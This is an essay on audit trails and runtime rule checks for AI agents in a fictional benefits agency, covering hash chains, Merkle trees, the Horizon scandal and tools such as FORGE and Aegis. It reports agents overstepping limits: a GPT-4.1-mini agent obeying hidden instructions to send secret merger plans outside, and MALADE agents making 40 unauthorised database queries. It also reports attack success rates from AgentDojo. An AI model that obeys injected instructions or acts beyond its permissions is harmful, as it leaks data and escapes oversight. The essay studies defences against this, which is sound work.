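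In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) built a small software library that chains entries by hash and can replay the chain to find the first mismatch. They write that a replay confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the record, which is too strong for a chain by itself. Someone with full access can recompute every hash, or delete the latest entry and leave a shorter chain that still passes. Unless someone kept a copy of the original chain, the forged one shows no sign of the change. Their fuller design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, and a public agency should probably require both.

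A digital signature is a value that a program computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. If the log server signs 42d6, an employee without the key can't sign the forged replacement, but the agency can because it owns the key. Even then, a tribunal that already holds the signed 42d6 can compare the two signatures and prove that someone used the agency's key to sign two different histories of the same three entries.

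### One entry among a million

An examiner who checks entry 1 against the last hash of a chain has to recompute every hash in between, which is slow when the log is long. A Merkle tree shortens this check by hashing entries in pairs.

With three entries, the program hashes each one, giving *a*, *b* and *c*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *d*. Entry 3 has no partner yet, so the program hashes *c* with a blank to get *e*. It hashes *d* and *e* together to get the root, which depends on all three entries. To prove that entry 1 is in the log, the agency gives the examiner the entry, *b* and *e*. The examiner hashes the entry to get *a*, hashes *a* with *b* to get *d*, hashes *d* with *e*, and compares the result with the root that the agency signed earlier. If anyone has changed a digit in entry 1, the roots differ.

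Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree, and the proof needs one hash per level. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, a log of 1,000,000 entries fits in a tree of 20 levels, so about 20 hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in the log. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is about 640 bytes. The tenant's lawyer could check it on a phone without seeing any other claimant's file.

Merkle's tree summarises a fixed set of data, but a log gets a new root with every entry, and a dishonest agency might sign a root on Tuesday that contradicts Monday's. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a version for growing logs, the "history tree", which lets the agency prove that the new log begins with the old one. Suppose the tenant's log gains a fourth entry, whose hash is *f*. The agency gives the examiner *d*, *c* and *f*. The examiner rebuilds the old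 root from *d*, *c* and a blank, and the new root from *d*, *c* and *f*. If both match the signed roots, the first three entries are the same in both logs.

Crosby and Wallach report that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. If the fictional agency logs 200 entries for each of its 4,000 daily decisions, it produces 800,000 entries a day, which that prototype could have processed in under eight minutes. Computing demands are therefore a weak reason to leave a log unprotected. Nordberg (2014) pointed out in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that vouch for websites, uses Merkle trees in the same way, so the technique has also been tried in practice on a large scale.

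Tamper-evident records expose tampering only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they require auditors to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show one history to the tribunal and another to claimants.

### What an unaltered record leaves open

Proof that a record is unaltered does not show that it is complete, true, or the work of the person it names. Even that proof requires witnesses outside the agency's control. Each day, the agency could send the signed root hash of its log to the ombudsman, the tribunal and a claimants' organisation, so that it would need the help of all three to change earlier records without detection.

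A hash chain cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose an agent stops the tenant's payment through an old maintenance tool that never writes to the log. Every hash still checks out, because the event never entered the chain. Sequence numbers can reveal the gap if something other than the log issues them. If the payment system numbers its own stop orders and the log skips from 4,117 to 4,119, an examiner knows to look for 4,118. Numbers assigned by the log would show no gap, because the log numbers only the events it receives. For the same reason, the agency should number each claim on receipt, so that an unanswered claim still leaves a trace.

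Ensuring that a record is true is harder than showing that it has not been altered. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious sender could insert garbage into their log. An honest sender can also do so by accident, as when the wage register credits the tenant with a stranger's €1,300. To catch such an error, an examiner needs a source that does not depend on the register, such as the tenant's payslip or bank statement. Another department's copy of the register would not help, because it would repeat the error.

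A signature shows only that someone used a particular key. If eight agents share a key, the signature can't identify which one suspended a payment, and if an official leaves a key on a shared computer, a colleague can approve suspensions in that official's name. Good key management means giving each agent and official a separate key, storing it where others can't copy it, and cancelling it when it leaks or its holder leaves. Even then, a valid signature doesn't show that the official read the file.

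Ojewale and colleagues want the people behind a system to leave signed records too. In their design, software captures events, a store chains them together, and auditors query the store. The events include approvals, attestations and waivers of normal controls, each recorded with the responsible person, the reason and the scope. If the agency replaced its agent's model on 1 March and suspended the tenant on 9 March, the trail would show which version was running and who had approved it. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the idea to single actions, linking an agent's proposal, the context, the policy decision and the outcome in one cryptographic chain. Such links show which records belong together and in what order. As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, the links don't show that one event caused another, and an approval with a dishonest reason is as secure as any other entry.

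### What a blockchain adds

Sekar's design puts the record on a blockchain, and Li (2025) makes the general case for doing so in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*. Li argues that one party usually controls the platform where ordinary logs are kept, so outsiders have to trust that party. Li says agents from different organisations should instead sign their actions and anchor them in a shared ledger.

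The argument is good where organisations distrust one another. Suppose the tax office runs the wage register, a private company runs the agent, and the benefits agency pays the tenant. After a wrongful suspension, the tax office would prefer the record to show that it sent the right figure, and the benefits agency that it received the wrong one. If all three hold copies and every new entry needs the consent of at least two, none of them can alter the record alone, though two could still collude. They also don't have to agree on a record-keeper they all trust.

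A blockchain adds much less when one agency controls every node, meaning every computer that holds a copy, because the agency can instruct all of them to accept a new history. The copies protect against a failed disk, as a backup would, and against a rogue administrator who can reach only one machine. Whatever its use for enforcing rules, such a blockchain gives the public weaker evidence than a daily Merkle root held by outside witnesses. Li concedes that immutable ledgers are slow and costly for real-time systems, and suggests anchoring selected hashes in batches. The blockchain then serves mainly to publish Merkle roots, which a newspaper could also do. Ojewale and colleagues mention a ledger run by a neutral party as another option for several organisations.

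The main advantage of these records is their permanence. An agency can't back-date an entry to suggest that it considered hardship in time, and an embarrassing decision is still on record when an appeal comes up years later. But false inputs become permanent too. The stranger's €1,300 stays on the ledger, and other agencies' software may treat it as more reliable because it is stored there.

This objection confuses two uses of the figure. The false figure should stay in the record as evidence of why the agency suspended the payment, because the tenant needs it to win the appeal, but the agency has to stop using it immediately as the tenant's income when making decisions. The agency can do both by adding a correction that points to the old entry and making its software read only the corrected value. It should store only protected hashes of personal data on the ledger, so that it can still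 delete the originals. Crosby and Wallach's tree combines protection with deletion without a blockchain, by letting an operator remove old events under agreed rules and prove that it removed nothing else.

### Proving that everyone got the same rule

Agencies sometimes have good reason to keep a rule secret. If the benefits agency published the formula it uses to select claims for a fraud check, dishonest claimants could arrange their figures to avoid it. Honest claimants still have an interest in knowing that the agency used one formula for everybody. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed a way to give them that assurance. In the agency's case it would work roughly as follows:

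1. Before it decides any case, the agency combines the formula with a secret random value, hashes the result and publishes the hash. This is a commitment. It hides the formula, but the agency can't later substitute another one.
2. The agency makes a similar commitment to each claimant's data.
3. With each outcome, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the committed formula, applied to the committed data, gives this outcome.
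4. The claimant or an overseer checks the proof. If a court later orders the agency to disclose the formula, the court can compare it with the published hash.

Because everyone checks against the same hash, the agency can't secretly use a harsher formula for some people. According to a summary of Kroll's research in Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms*, the method can show that a decision policy operated validly even when all or part of it is secret. Balkinization's *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a short account of the proposal, recommends that policymakers think in terms of invariants, facts about a system that hold for any input. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a related scheme that uses a blockchain to let the public audit secret records against secret rules.

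Proof that an agency applied the same formula to everyone doesn't show that the formula is correct. If the formula treats a six-week job as permanent, every tenant in temporary work gets the same wrong result, each with a valid proof. The proof would also be valid if the agency had committed to the wrong data, such as a stranger's wages. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. This seems right, and it limits the proposal without refuting it. The proof rules out inconsistent treatment, but an overseer still has to read the formula to find other kinds of abuse.

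The method also works better for a formula than for an agent. An agency could commit to a particular language model, but the model's output can vary randomly, so two tenants with identical cases might still get opposite decisions, each with a valid proof that the same model had handled the case. The agency would at least have to commit to the source of randomness in advance. Otherwise it could rerun a case until it got the answer it wanted.

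### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The argument for audit assumes that examiners can trust the record. Courts in England and Wales trusted the records of Horizon, the Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office introduced in 1999. Horizon showed shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran the branches for theft and fraud. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

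Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once excluded a statement from a computer unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Post Office had itself argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

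*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, notes that the threshold for rebutting the presumption is low in principle. Once it is rebutted, the prosecution must prove that the system worked. But the subpostmasters couldn't see the software's faults from their counters, and the Post Office did not disclose the bugs it knew about, Solicitors Journal reports. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* calls the challenge "usually insurmountable". In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser concluded in a civil case brought by a group of subpostmasters that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

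In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon IT system published the first volume of its final report, which covers the human impact and compensation. The Independent reports that the inquiry found Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves as a direct result of the scandal. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes ordeals ranging from liability for small sums to wrongful imprisonment. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* put the rest of the report at September 2026 at the earliest and described even that date as unlikely.

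A hash chain would not have protected subpostmasters whose shortfalls came from bugs. Horizon would have written the false balance, the chain would have preserved it, and the prosecutor could have truthfully told the jury that nobody had tampered with the record, which might well have made a conviction more likely. Separate keys would have distinguished entries made at the counter from any made elsewhere, but the defendants mainly lacked evidence from outside the accounts, above all evidence of what the Post Office itself knew about bugs. A benefits agency that wants others to trust its log should therefore disclose the known faults of its agent and data sources along with the entries.

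Reform has been slow. In May 2022 a justice minister said that the government had "no plans to review the presumption", according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022). In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to cover software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. The consultation closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The ministry has cautioned that new evidence rules would not address deliberate failures to disclose, according to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025).

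The United States has had similar trouble. A proposed federal rule would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The committee responsible sent the proposal back for revision in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some critics feared that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need.

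The British review concerns only criminal proceedings. If the benefits agency prosecuted the tenant for fraud based on its agent's log, a new rule might require it to show that the software worked. The proposed reform would not apply if the agency only stopped the rent money and the tenant appealed to a tribunal.

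## Checking an action against rules before it takes effect

In protocol-based validation, a program outside the agent compares each proposed action with written rules, and the action takes effect only if it passes. This check can help the tenant before the rent money stops, while even a perfectly secure record helps only afterward.

Agencies can also control an agent by putting an instruction in its prompt, the text that tells a language model what to do. "Never suspend a payment without considering hardship" makes a wrongful suspension less likely, but nothing stops the agent if it ignores the instruction. Access permissions are stricter, since an agent without permission to suspend payments can't suspend any. But *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that permissions usually don't depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent with permission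 to suspend payments can do so even if it hasn't looked up the tenant's rent. Reviewers can consider the whole history afterwards, but by then the payment has stopped.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) prompted an agent not to leak secrets, then asked it to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. The instructions claimed that the head of security had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside auditor. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, sent the plans in all five trials. When an external check examined its outgoing email, the agent sent the plans in none of the trials and still completed a harmless email task every time. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model, so newer agents may resist such tricks better, but the external check doesn't depend on the agent resisting them.

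### A policy as a function

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a deterministic function, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. In slightly simplified notation it is π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1], with these inputs:

- *A* is the agent's identity, including registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- *P* is its path, the steps it has completed so far in the case.
- *s* is the action it proposes to take next.
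- *Σ* is information shared across all agents, such as a tribunal's order to freeze a certain type of suspension.

A policy outputs the probability that the action would violate it. Most useful policies return only 0 or 1. The hardship rule, for example, returns 1 if *s* suspends a payment and *P* contains no hardship assessment. An access permission is a policy whose output depends only on the agent and the type of action. A prompt is not a policy in this sense because it doesn't evaluate anything.

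When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their outputs as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which they describe as the probability that the action violates at least one. This is correct only if the violations are independent. The score also climbs quickly as policies are added. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so the engine could block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The individual scores are not yet probabilities, because nobody has enough labelled cases to calibrate them. A benefits agency would do better with rules that return 0 or 1, because a tenant can dispute a specific reason such as "nobody assessed hardship" but can't dispute a score of 0.64.

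Determinism matters most when someone challenges a decision. Suppose the tenant appeals in November against a suspension in March. An auditor can rerun the check on the stored inputs, using the rules in force in March, and compare the verdicts. The log must include the shared information as it stood in March, because other cases keep changing it. If the verdicts differ, the record or the software is faulty. Rerunning the agent would be a less reliable test, because an agent can reach a different decision by chance. Matching verdicts show only that the check applied its rules, which may themselves have been bad.

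If an agency wants a language model to judge part of a case, Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating the model's answer as another step in the path. An auditor can then confirm that the rules gave the right verdict on that answer, but not that the model would give the same answer again.

The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine, so their confidence in the approach needs support from independent tests.

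### One suspension, step by step

Palumbo and colleagues write their policies in Datalog, a simple logic language for deriving conclusions from facts. In a similar style, the fictional agency might have these rules for suspensions:

```
Deny(s)      if  Suspends(s) and WagesWithinLimit(s)
Deny(s)      if  Suspends(s) and not HardshipAssessedBefore(s)
Escalate(s)  if  Suspends(s) and LetterOnFile(s) and not OfficialReadLetter(s)
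Allow(s)     if  Suspends(s)
```

A denial overrides everything else, and an escalation overrides permission, so the last line applies only to suspensions that trigger none of the others. The second rule requires a lookup of the tenant's rent and savings before the proposed suspension. The agency should also require the lookup to belong to the current case, or an assessment from two years ago would satisfy the rule.

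The tenant's suspension would go through the check as follows:

1. *Interception.* The agent asks the payment system to suspend the housing support. A gateway, which is a program between the two, holds the request.
2. *Collection of facts.* The gateway verifies which agent is asking, what the request would do, and what has already happened in the case. The wage register returned €1,300, against a limit of €1,200. The agent looked up the rent and savings. The tenant's letter is on file, and no official has read it.
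3. *Evaluation.* The wages exceed the limit and the hardship lookups exist, so neither denial applies. The unread letter triggers the third rule.
4. *Verdict.* The gateway escalates the case, and the payment continues while an official reads the letter. Without a letter, it would have allowed the suspension. Without the savings lookup, it would have denied it and told the agent why, so that the agent could do the lookup and try again.
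5. *Record.* The gateway logs the facts, the version of the rules, the verdict and the official's eventual decision. As Nian and colleagues argue, even a blocked action needs an explanation, and a human override needs a known origin.

The agent might instead propose to reduce the payment to zero. The tenant would lose the same money, but none of the four rules mentions reductions. In the system Palumbo and colleagues built, the verdict then depends on a default the operator chose in advance. A default of "allow" lets the reduction through, while a default of "deny" stops it along with every harmless action that no rule covers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that manage computer systems, points out that the harm often depends on an action's details rather than its name. For example, a command that sets how many copies of a program should run is dangerous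 when the number is zero. The benefits agency should likewise write rules about how much money the claimant would lose, whatever the agent calls the action. It could also escalate by default any action that leaves a claimant with less money.

Missing facts need similar care, because Datalog treats any fact it can't find or derive as false. That is safe for the hardship rule, which denies the suspension if the assessment is missing. But a rule that denied suspensions for claimants in hospital would allow one whenever nobody had recorded the hospital stay. One of Palumbo and colleagues' own policies checked where a message was going and would have passed a message with an empty destination field, so they added a rule for empty fields. An auditor can conclude that a log has too little information, but a check has to determine what happens to the action, so the closest equivalent is usually to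 escalate the case.

The check can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues want the engine to block every action when it does, at least where regulation demands guarantees. This protects the tenant, whose payments continue, but a new claimant would wait for a first payment until somebody repaired the software. The agency therefore needs officials who can approve urgent claims by hand.

### Rule engines, smart contracts and tokens

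Software engineers call writing such rules in executable form "policy as code". GovStack's *The Governance Model*, part of a set of specifications for digital government, contrasts a PDF stating that an agency must keep data for five years with a rule at the gateway that rejects requests to delete it sooner. The agency doesn't have to write software to evaluate the rules, because engines such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar already do this for other programs. In the design described in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway identifies the agent, user and tool to the engine and passes on the details of the request and some facts about the session. One set of rules can then govern many agents, and the agency can amend it without retraining any of them.

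GovStack is less clear about how much autonomy this permits. It argues that people cannot effectively oversee software agents that transact at machine speed, so oversight must be built into the platform. Yet it puts welfare grants in its highest risk tier, where a person must review every decision before it takes effect. An agency that followed this advice would have agents prepare grants and officials decide on them.

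A rule engine also needs a description of what each tool does. In the Canadian government's example of unauthorised action, an agent closed service requests by accident because certain replies marked them as resolved. A rule against closing requests would not have helped if the tool was described to the engine only as "send reply". *ToolGuardian* (2026) addresses this problem by examining a tool's description, its source code, and its behaviour in mock and real runs. It turns the results into facts for its rules, which determine whether to admit the tool and then whether to allow each use.

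Sekar's design would write the rules as smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain ledger. The computers that maintain the ledger each run the program and accept a change only if enough of them get the same result, so the program has to be deterministic. As with shared records, this is useful mainly when several organisations are involved, because none of them can quietly skip or rewrite a rule alone. But a smart contract directly controls only what is on the ledger. The tenant's rent comes from a bank account, so the contract can prevent a wrongful suspension only if the payment system can't act without the contract's approval. The wage figure also comes from outside the ledger, and the contract can't verify it. A single agency would do better with an ordinary rule engine, whose rules are easier to correct.

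*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) is a draft standard for organisations that need to check one another's agents. Each request is tested against the agent's identity, its authority to take that type of action, and current policy. The system then admits, denies or escalates the request. If it admits the request, it issues an execution token, a signed permission that expires quickly and works once, for that action only. A payment system, for example, acts only on a valid token. This is the draft's best idea, because the payment system does not have to assume that a request was checked.

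The draft's risk score is harder to defend for benefits decisions. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds points for features of the request. A payment starts at 35, a sensitive record adds 15, and working outside normal hours adds another 15. For an agent with standard autonomy, the system approves scores up to 39, escalates scores from 40 to 69, and denies anything higher. A payment that involves a sensitive record would score 50 and go to a person, while one that involves a restricted record, worth 45 points, would score 80 and be denied. After three denials within ten minutes, the system temporarily blocks further requests from the agent. These rules may help to catch a hijacked agent, but the score doesn't depend on whether the tenant is entitled to the money. Fernandez supplies test cases with known answers, which can be used to check that a program calculates the score as specified, but not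 whether 39 is the right threshold.

### What the check guarantees

Palumbo and colleagues prove that if complete mediation and faithful observation both hold, an action that the rules deny never takes effect. The proof follows almost directly from the design, because every action waits for a verdict and evaluating the rules always ends in a single answer. The guarantee assumes nothing about the agent, which may be confused or under an attacker's influence, and this is an advantage over prompts and training. However, it holds only relative to the rules, so it doesn't cover mistakes in turning law into code.

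*Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, traces the requirement of complete mediation to Anderson's 1972 "reference monitor", which has to get control at every relevant event, block violations, and be safe from tampering. Current tools check only actions that pass through the software they are connected to. Requiring a token at the payment system would help close this gap at the agency if the requirement also applied to its old maintenance tools.

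Faithful observation demands more of a benefits agency than of the systems tested by Palumbo and colleagues, who require the facts to describe accurately the system's events, how they depended on one another, and who was involved. If the €1,300 in the wage register belongs to a stranger, the facts used in the check can still describe accurately what the register returned, and the tenant loses the money anyway. The agency can address part of this problem with a structural rule that blocks any suspension until the tenant has seen the wage figure and had ten days to dispute it. This would give the person most likely to notice a mistake a chance to report it before the suspension, although the register itself could still be wrong.

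The guarantee also weakens when a rule relies on a language model. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a manager's agent asked a personal assistant whether Alex was free that week. The assistant's first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed pitch. A rule that used a language model to look for private reasons rejected this reply, and the second version gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule is probabilistic. If the model had missed the reference to doctor's appointments, the manager would have learned about Alex's health.

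Some requirements cannot be enforced this way even if both conditions hold. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Any violation is visible in the events so far, and no later event can undo it. The hardship rule is a safety property because a suspension without an earlier assessment breaks it permanently. Basin (2012) notes that access rules based on an agent's history are generally safety properties too.

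A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce the rule "every claim eventually gets an answer." An answer could still come however long a claimant has waited, so the monitor can never establish a violation from the events so far, and halting the agent wouldn't produce an answer. A 30-day deadline makes the violation detectable on day 31, but the monitor still can't prevent it. *More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also insert actions, or suppress one action and let the program continue. The gateway already suppresses actions when it blocks a suspension and lets the agent try something else. If it could also insert actions, it could hand every unanswered claim to an official on day 25. This would help with neglected claims, which otherwise never reach the check.

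Other requirements can't be judged from one run of a program. *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of whether information flows from one variable to another. The agency has the same problem if it wants to guarantee that a claimant's nationality made no difference, because the monitor records only the agent's actual actions, not what it would have done with a different nationality in the file. The agency could partly address this by treating the year's cases as one long history and escalating any decision that contradicts an earlier one on an identical file. It would have to test the agent on altered files to find out whether nationality matters.

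### FORGE in practice

Palumbo and colleagues built a tool called FORGE. It keeps a graph of which messages, tool results and approvals may have influenced each later action, so a rule can depend on where a piece of information came from. When FORGE denies an action, it sends the agent an explanation. The check itself typically took less than a millisecond in their customer-service tests.

One test of FORGE used MALADE, a team of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. The rules required an agent to get a supervisor's approval before it queried a US Food and Drug Administration database. In 15 trials without FORGE, agents running on GPT-4.1 made 40 unauthorised queries. In 15 trials with it, they attempted 40 and FORGE blocked them all. After each denial, the agents sought approval and tried again. They answered all the research questions correctly with and without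 FORGE. The average trial took 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 seconds without it.

The result is less impressive as a test of approval. FORGE's message told a blocked agent to keep requesting approval until it succeeded. The rule ensured that an approval came before the query, but not that anyone had considered the request. An agency's hardship rule would have the same weakness if the agent could keep asking another program to confirm that hardship had been considered.

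A simulated airline help desk is closer to administration. Customers ask for cancellations, refunds and extra bags, and the agent must apply pages of conditions to each request. One customer, who booked by accident, rephrases the reason for cancelling, and another, who wants to cancel for a social event, keeps pressing for an exception. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 tasks four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the agents had the airline's conditions in their prompts, and in half of the runs FORGE also enforced a coded version. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 gained most, rising from 63.0 to 77.5 per cent, while Gemini fell from 82.5 to 81.0. In a retail version, where the agents already did better, the average rose only from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent.

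Blocking actions helps agents finish tasks. FORGE blocked at least one action in 68 of the 600 airline runs, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those, often because the explanation let it correct a mistake. Where FORGE never intervened, the success rate was 84.8 per cent with or without it, which suggests that the gain came from the interventions.

The scoring may hide some of FORGE's benefit because it depends mostly on whether the database ends up in the right state. Among the retail runs without FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues found 17 in which the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these still got full marks. An agency that judged its agents only by results would similarly overlook a missing hardship assessment whenever the decision happened to be right.

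AgentDojo is a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material that the agent reads. Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on these tasks. In the runs described here, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of results, itself a simple defence. The tool filter, another defence, uses a language model to choose in advance which tools the task needs, and blocks the rest.

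| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| With FORGE, rules on the origin of each detail | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| With FORGE, rules on everything the agent has read | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE's main policy cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the agents completed about a quarter fewer of their ordinary tasks. The tool filter provided most of the same protection with about half that loss. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the loss may differ for stronger agents, which might find more ways to finish a task within the rules.

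The strictest policy is worrying for benefits because it forbids consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted material, which includes claimants' letters. The agent could then suspend the tenant's payment only if it had not read the letter explaining that the job lasts six weeks. The policy on where each detail comes from is more suitable, because the agent could read the letter and still suspend the payment, as long as the claim number and the amount came from the agency's own records.

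### The cost of false stops

A check should be judged by how many legitimate actions it stops as well as how many attacks it blocks, since one that blocked everything would never permit a violation. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, report both figures for a tool that extracts the text from a proposed action, searches it for 22 patterns typical of attacks, applies the operator's policies, and then allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless actions (1.2 per cent). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model usually takes to respond.

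Forty-eight attacks are too few to show that Aegis rarely misses one. A tool that missed 6 per cent of attacks would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 48 (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95 per cent confidence the test can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent. If 10,000 of the agency's proposed actions broke a rule in a year, that rate would let 600 through. The calculation also assumes that the 48 are a random sample of future attacks, but Yuan and colleagues drew them from known techniques and concede that new variants may get past Aegis. *AgentTrust* (2026), a comparable tool with 170 rules, gave the wrong verdict in about 15 of 300 scenarios.

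None of the 48 attacks resembled a wrongful suspension. They included malicious database commands and attempts to steal data, which contain telltale text, whereas a request to stop the wrong tenant's payment looks like any other request to stop a payment.

At a false-stop rate of 1.2 per cent, the check would stop 12,000 of 1,000,000 valid decisions a year, or 48 every working day. This estimate is based on only six false stops, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent, or 4,000 to 26,000 decisions a year. The rate is also per action, and one decision may involve several. If the agent took ten checked actions per case and each had an independent 1.2 per cent chance of a false stop, about 11 per cent of valid decisions would be wrongly stopped at least once.

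The assumption that false stops occur independently is doubtful, however. All six were legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. If the agency's standard income query had the same form, Aegis might stop it in every case. An agency with no such queries might see no false stops of this type. Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the affected tool, which would probably solve the problem once somebody noticed it.

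A check's settings can affect how many attacks and legitimate actions it blocks. *Parallax* (2026) describes a check that blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting. Its strictest setting blocked the remaining three attacks, but also 36 per cent of the legitimate actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on another tool, Agent-Sentry, which learns normal behaviour from past runs and flags departures from it. It stopped 94.3 per cent of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1 per cent of harmless runs through.

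| Check | Harmless cases stopped in tests | At the same rate, per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallax, default | 0% | 0 |
| Aegis | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| Agent-Sentry | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| Parallax, strictest | 36% | 360,000 |

The zero is the least certain figure in the table, since 50 cases without a false stop are compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent. The tests also used different tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the tools. In a benefits agency, Agent-Sentry's method would tend to stop claims from people with unusual circumstances, such as several short jobs or a recent move from abroad, because it flags unusual patterns. Those people may well need the money soonest.

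The harm from a false stop depends on the action. If the check wrongly stops a suspension, the claimant keeps receiving money, and the agency may have to recover an overpayment. If it wrongly stops a grant, someone entitled to support goes without it until an official clears the case. An agency could reasonably accept many more false stops on suspensions than on grants, and should set separate thresholds for them. Aegis holds an action for up to five minutes while a person decides, which might be long enough for an engineer at a screen but not for an official who has to read a letter and phone an employer.

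The fictional agency can measure how often its rules flag valid decisions before anyone's payment depends on those rules. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules first in a mode that only flags actions. In one month of 20 working days, the agency would run 80,000 real decisions through the rules, compared with 500 harmless actions in the Aegis test, and officials could check a sample of the flagged decisions to see how many were valid. The rules would not block any decisions during that month, so officials would have to keep deciding the cases themselves.

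## Whether coded rules can express law and fairness

The argument for validation depends on the coded rules expressing what law and fairness require. FORGE's guarantee, for example, applies only after someone has turned the written policy into code.

An action can pass the check and still be wrong for any of four reasons. A programmer may mistranslate the law, for instance by comparing the tenant's gross wages with a limit the statute sets for net wages. The code may have been right until the legislature amended the statute. The law may require a judgement that comparing recorded fields cannot supply, such as whether a suspension would be reasonable. Or a year of decisions may be unfair as a whole, although an examiner would find nothing wrong with any one of them.

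### Translating statutes into code

Writing laws or policies in a form that software can run is often called "rules as code", though the term has no settled definition, according to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing. New Zealand began such work in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code in 2020, and its consumer regulator built a compliance tool on that code.

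Early coders largely treated turning law into code as literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers now question that approach. When a statute is ambiguous, the programmer has to choose a reading, and the software then applies it to everyone. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes a case from electronic vote counting in New South Wales, where the law did not make clear which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official specification contradicted itself on the point. The certified software followed the defective reading and changed the result of a council election.

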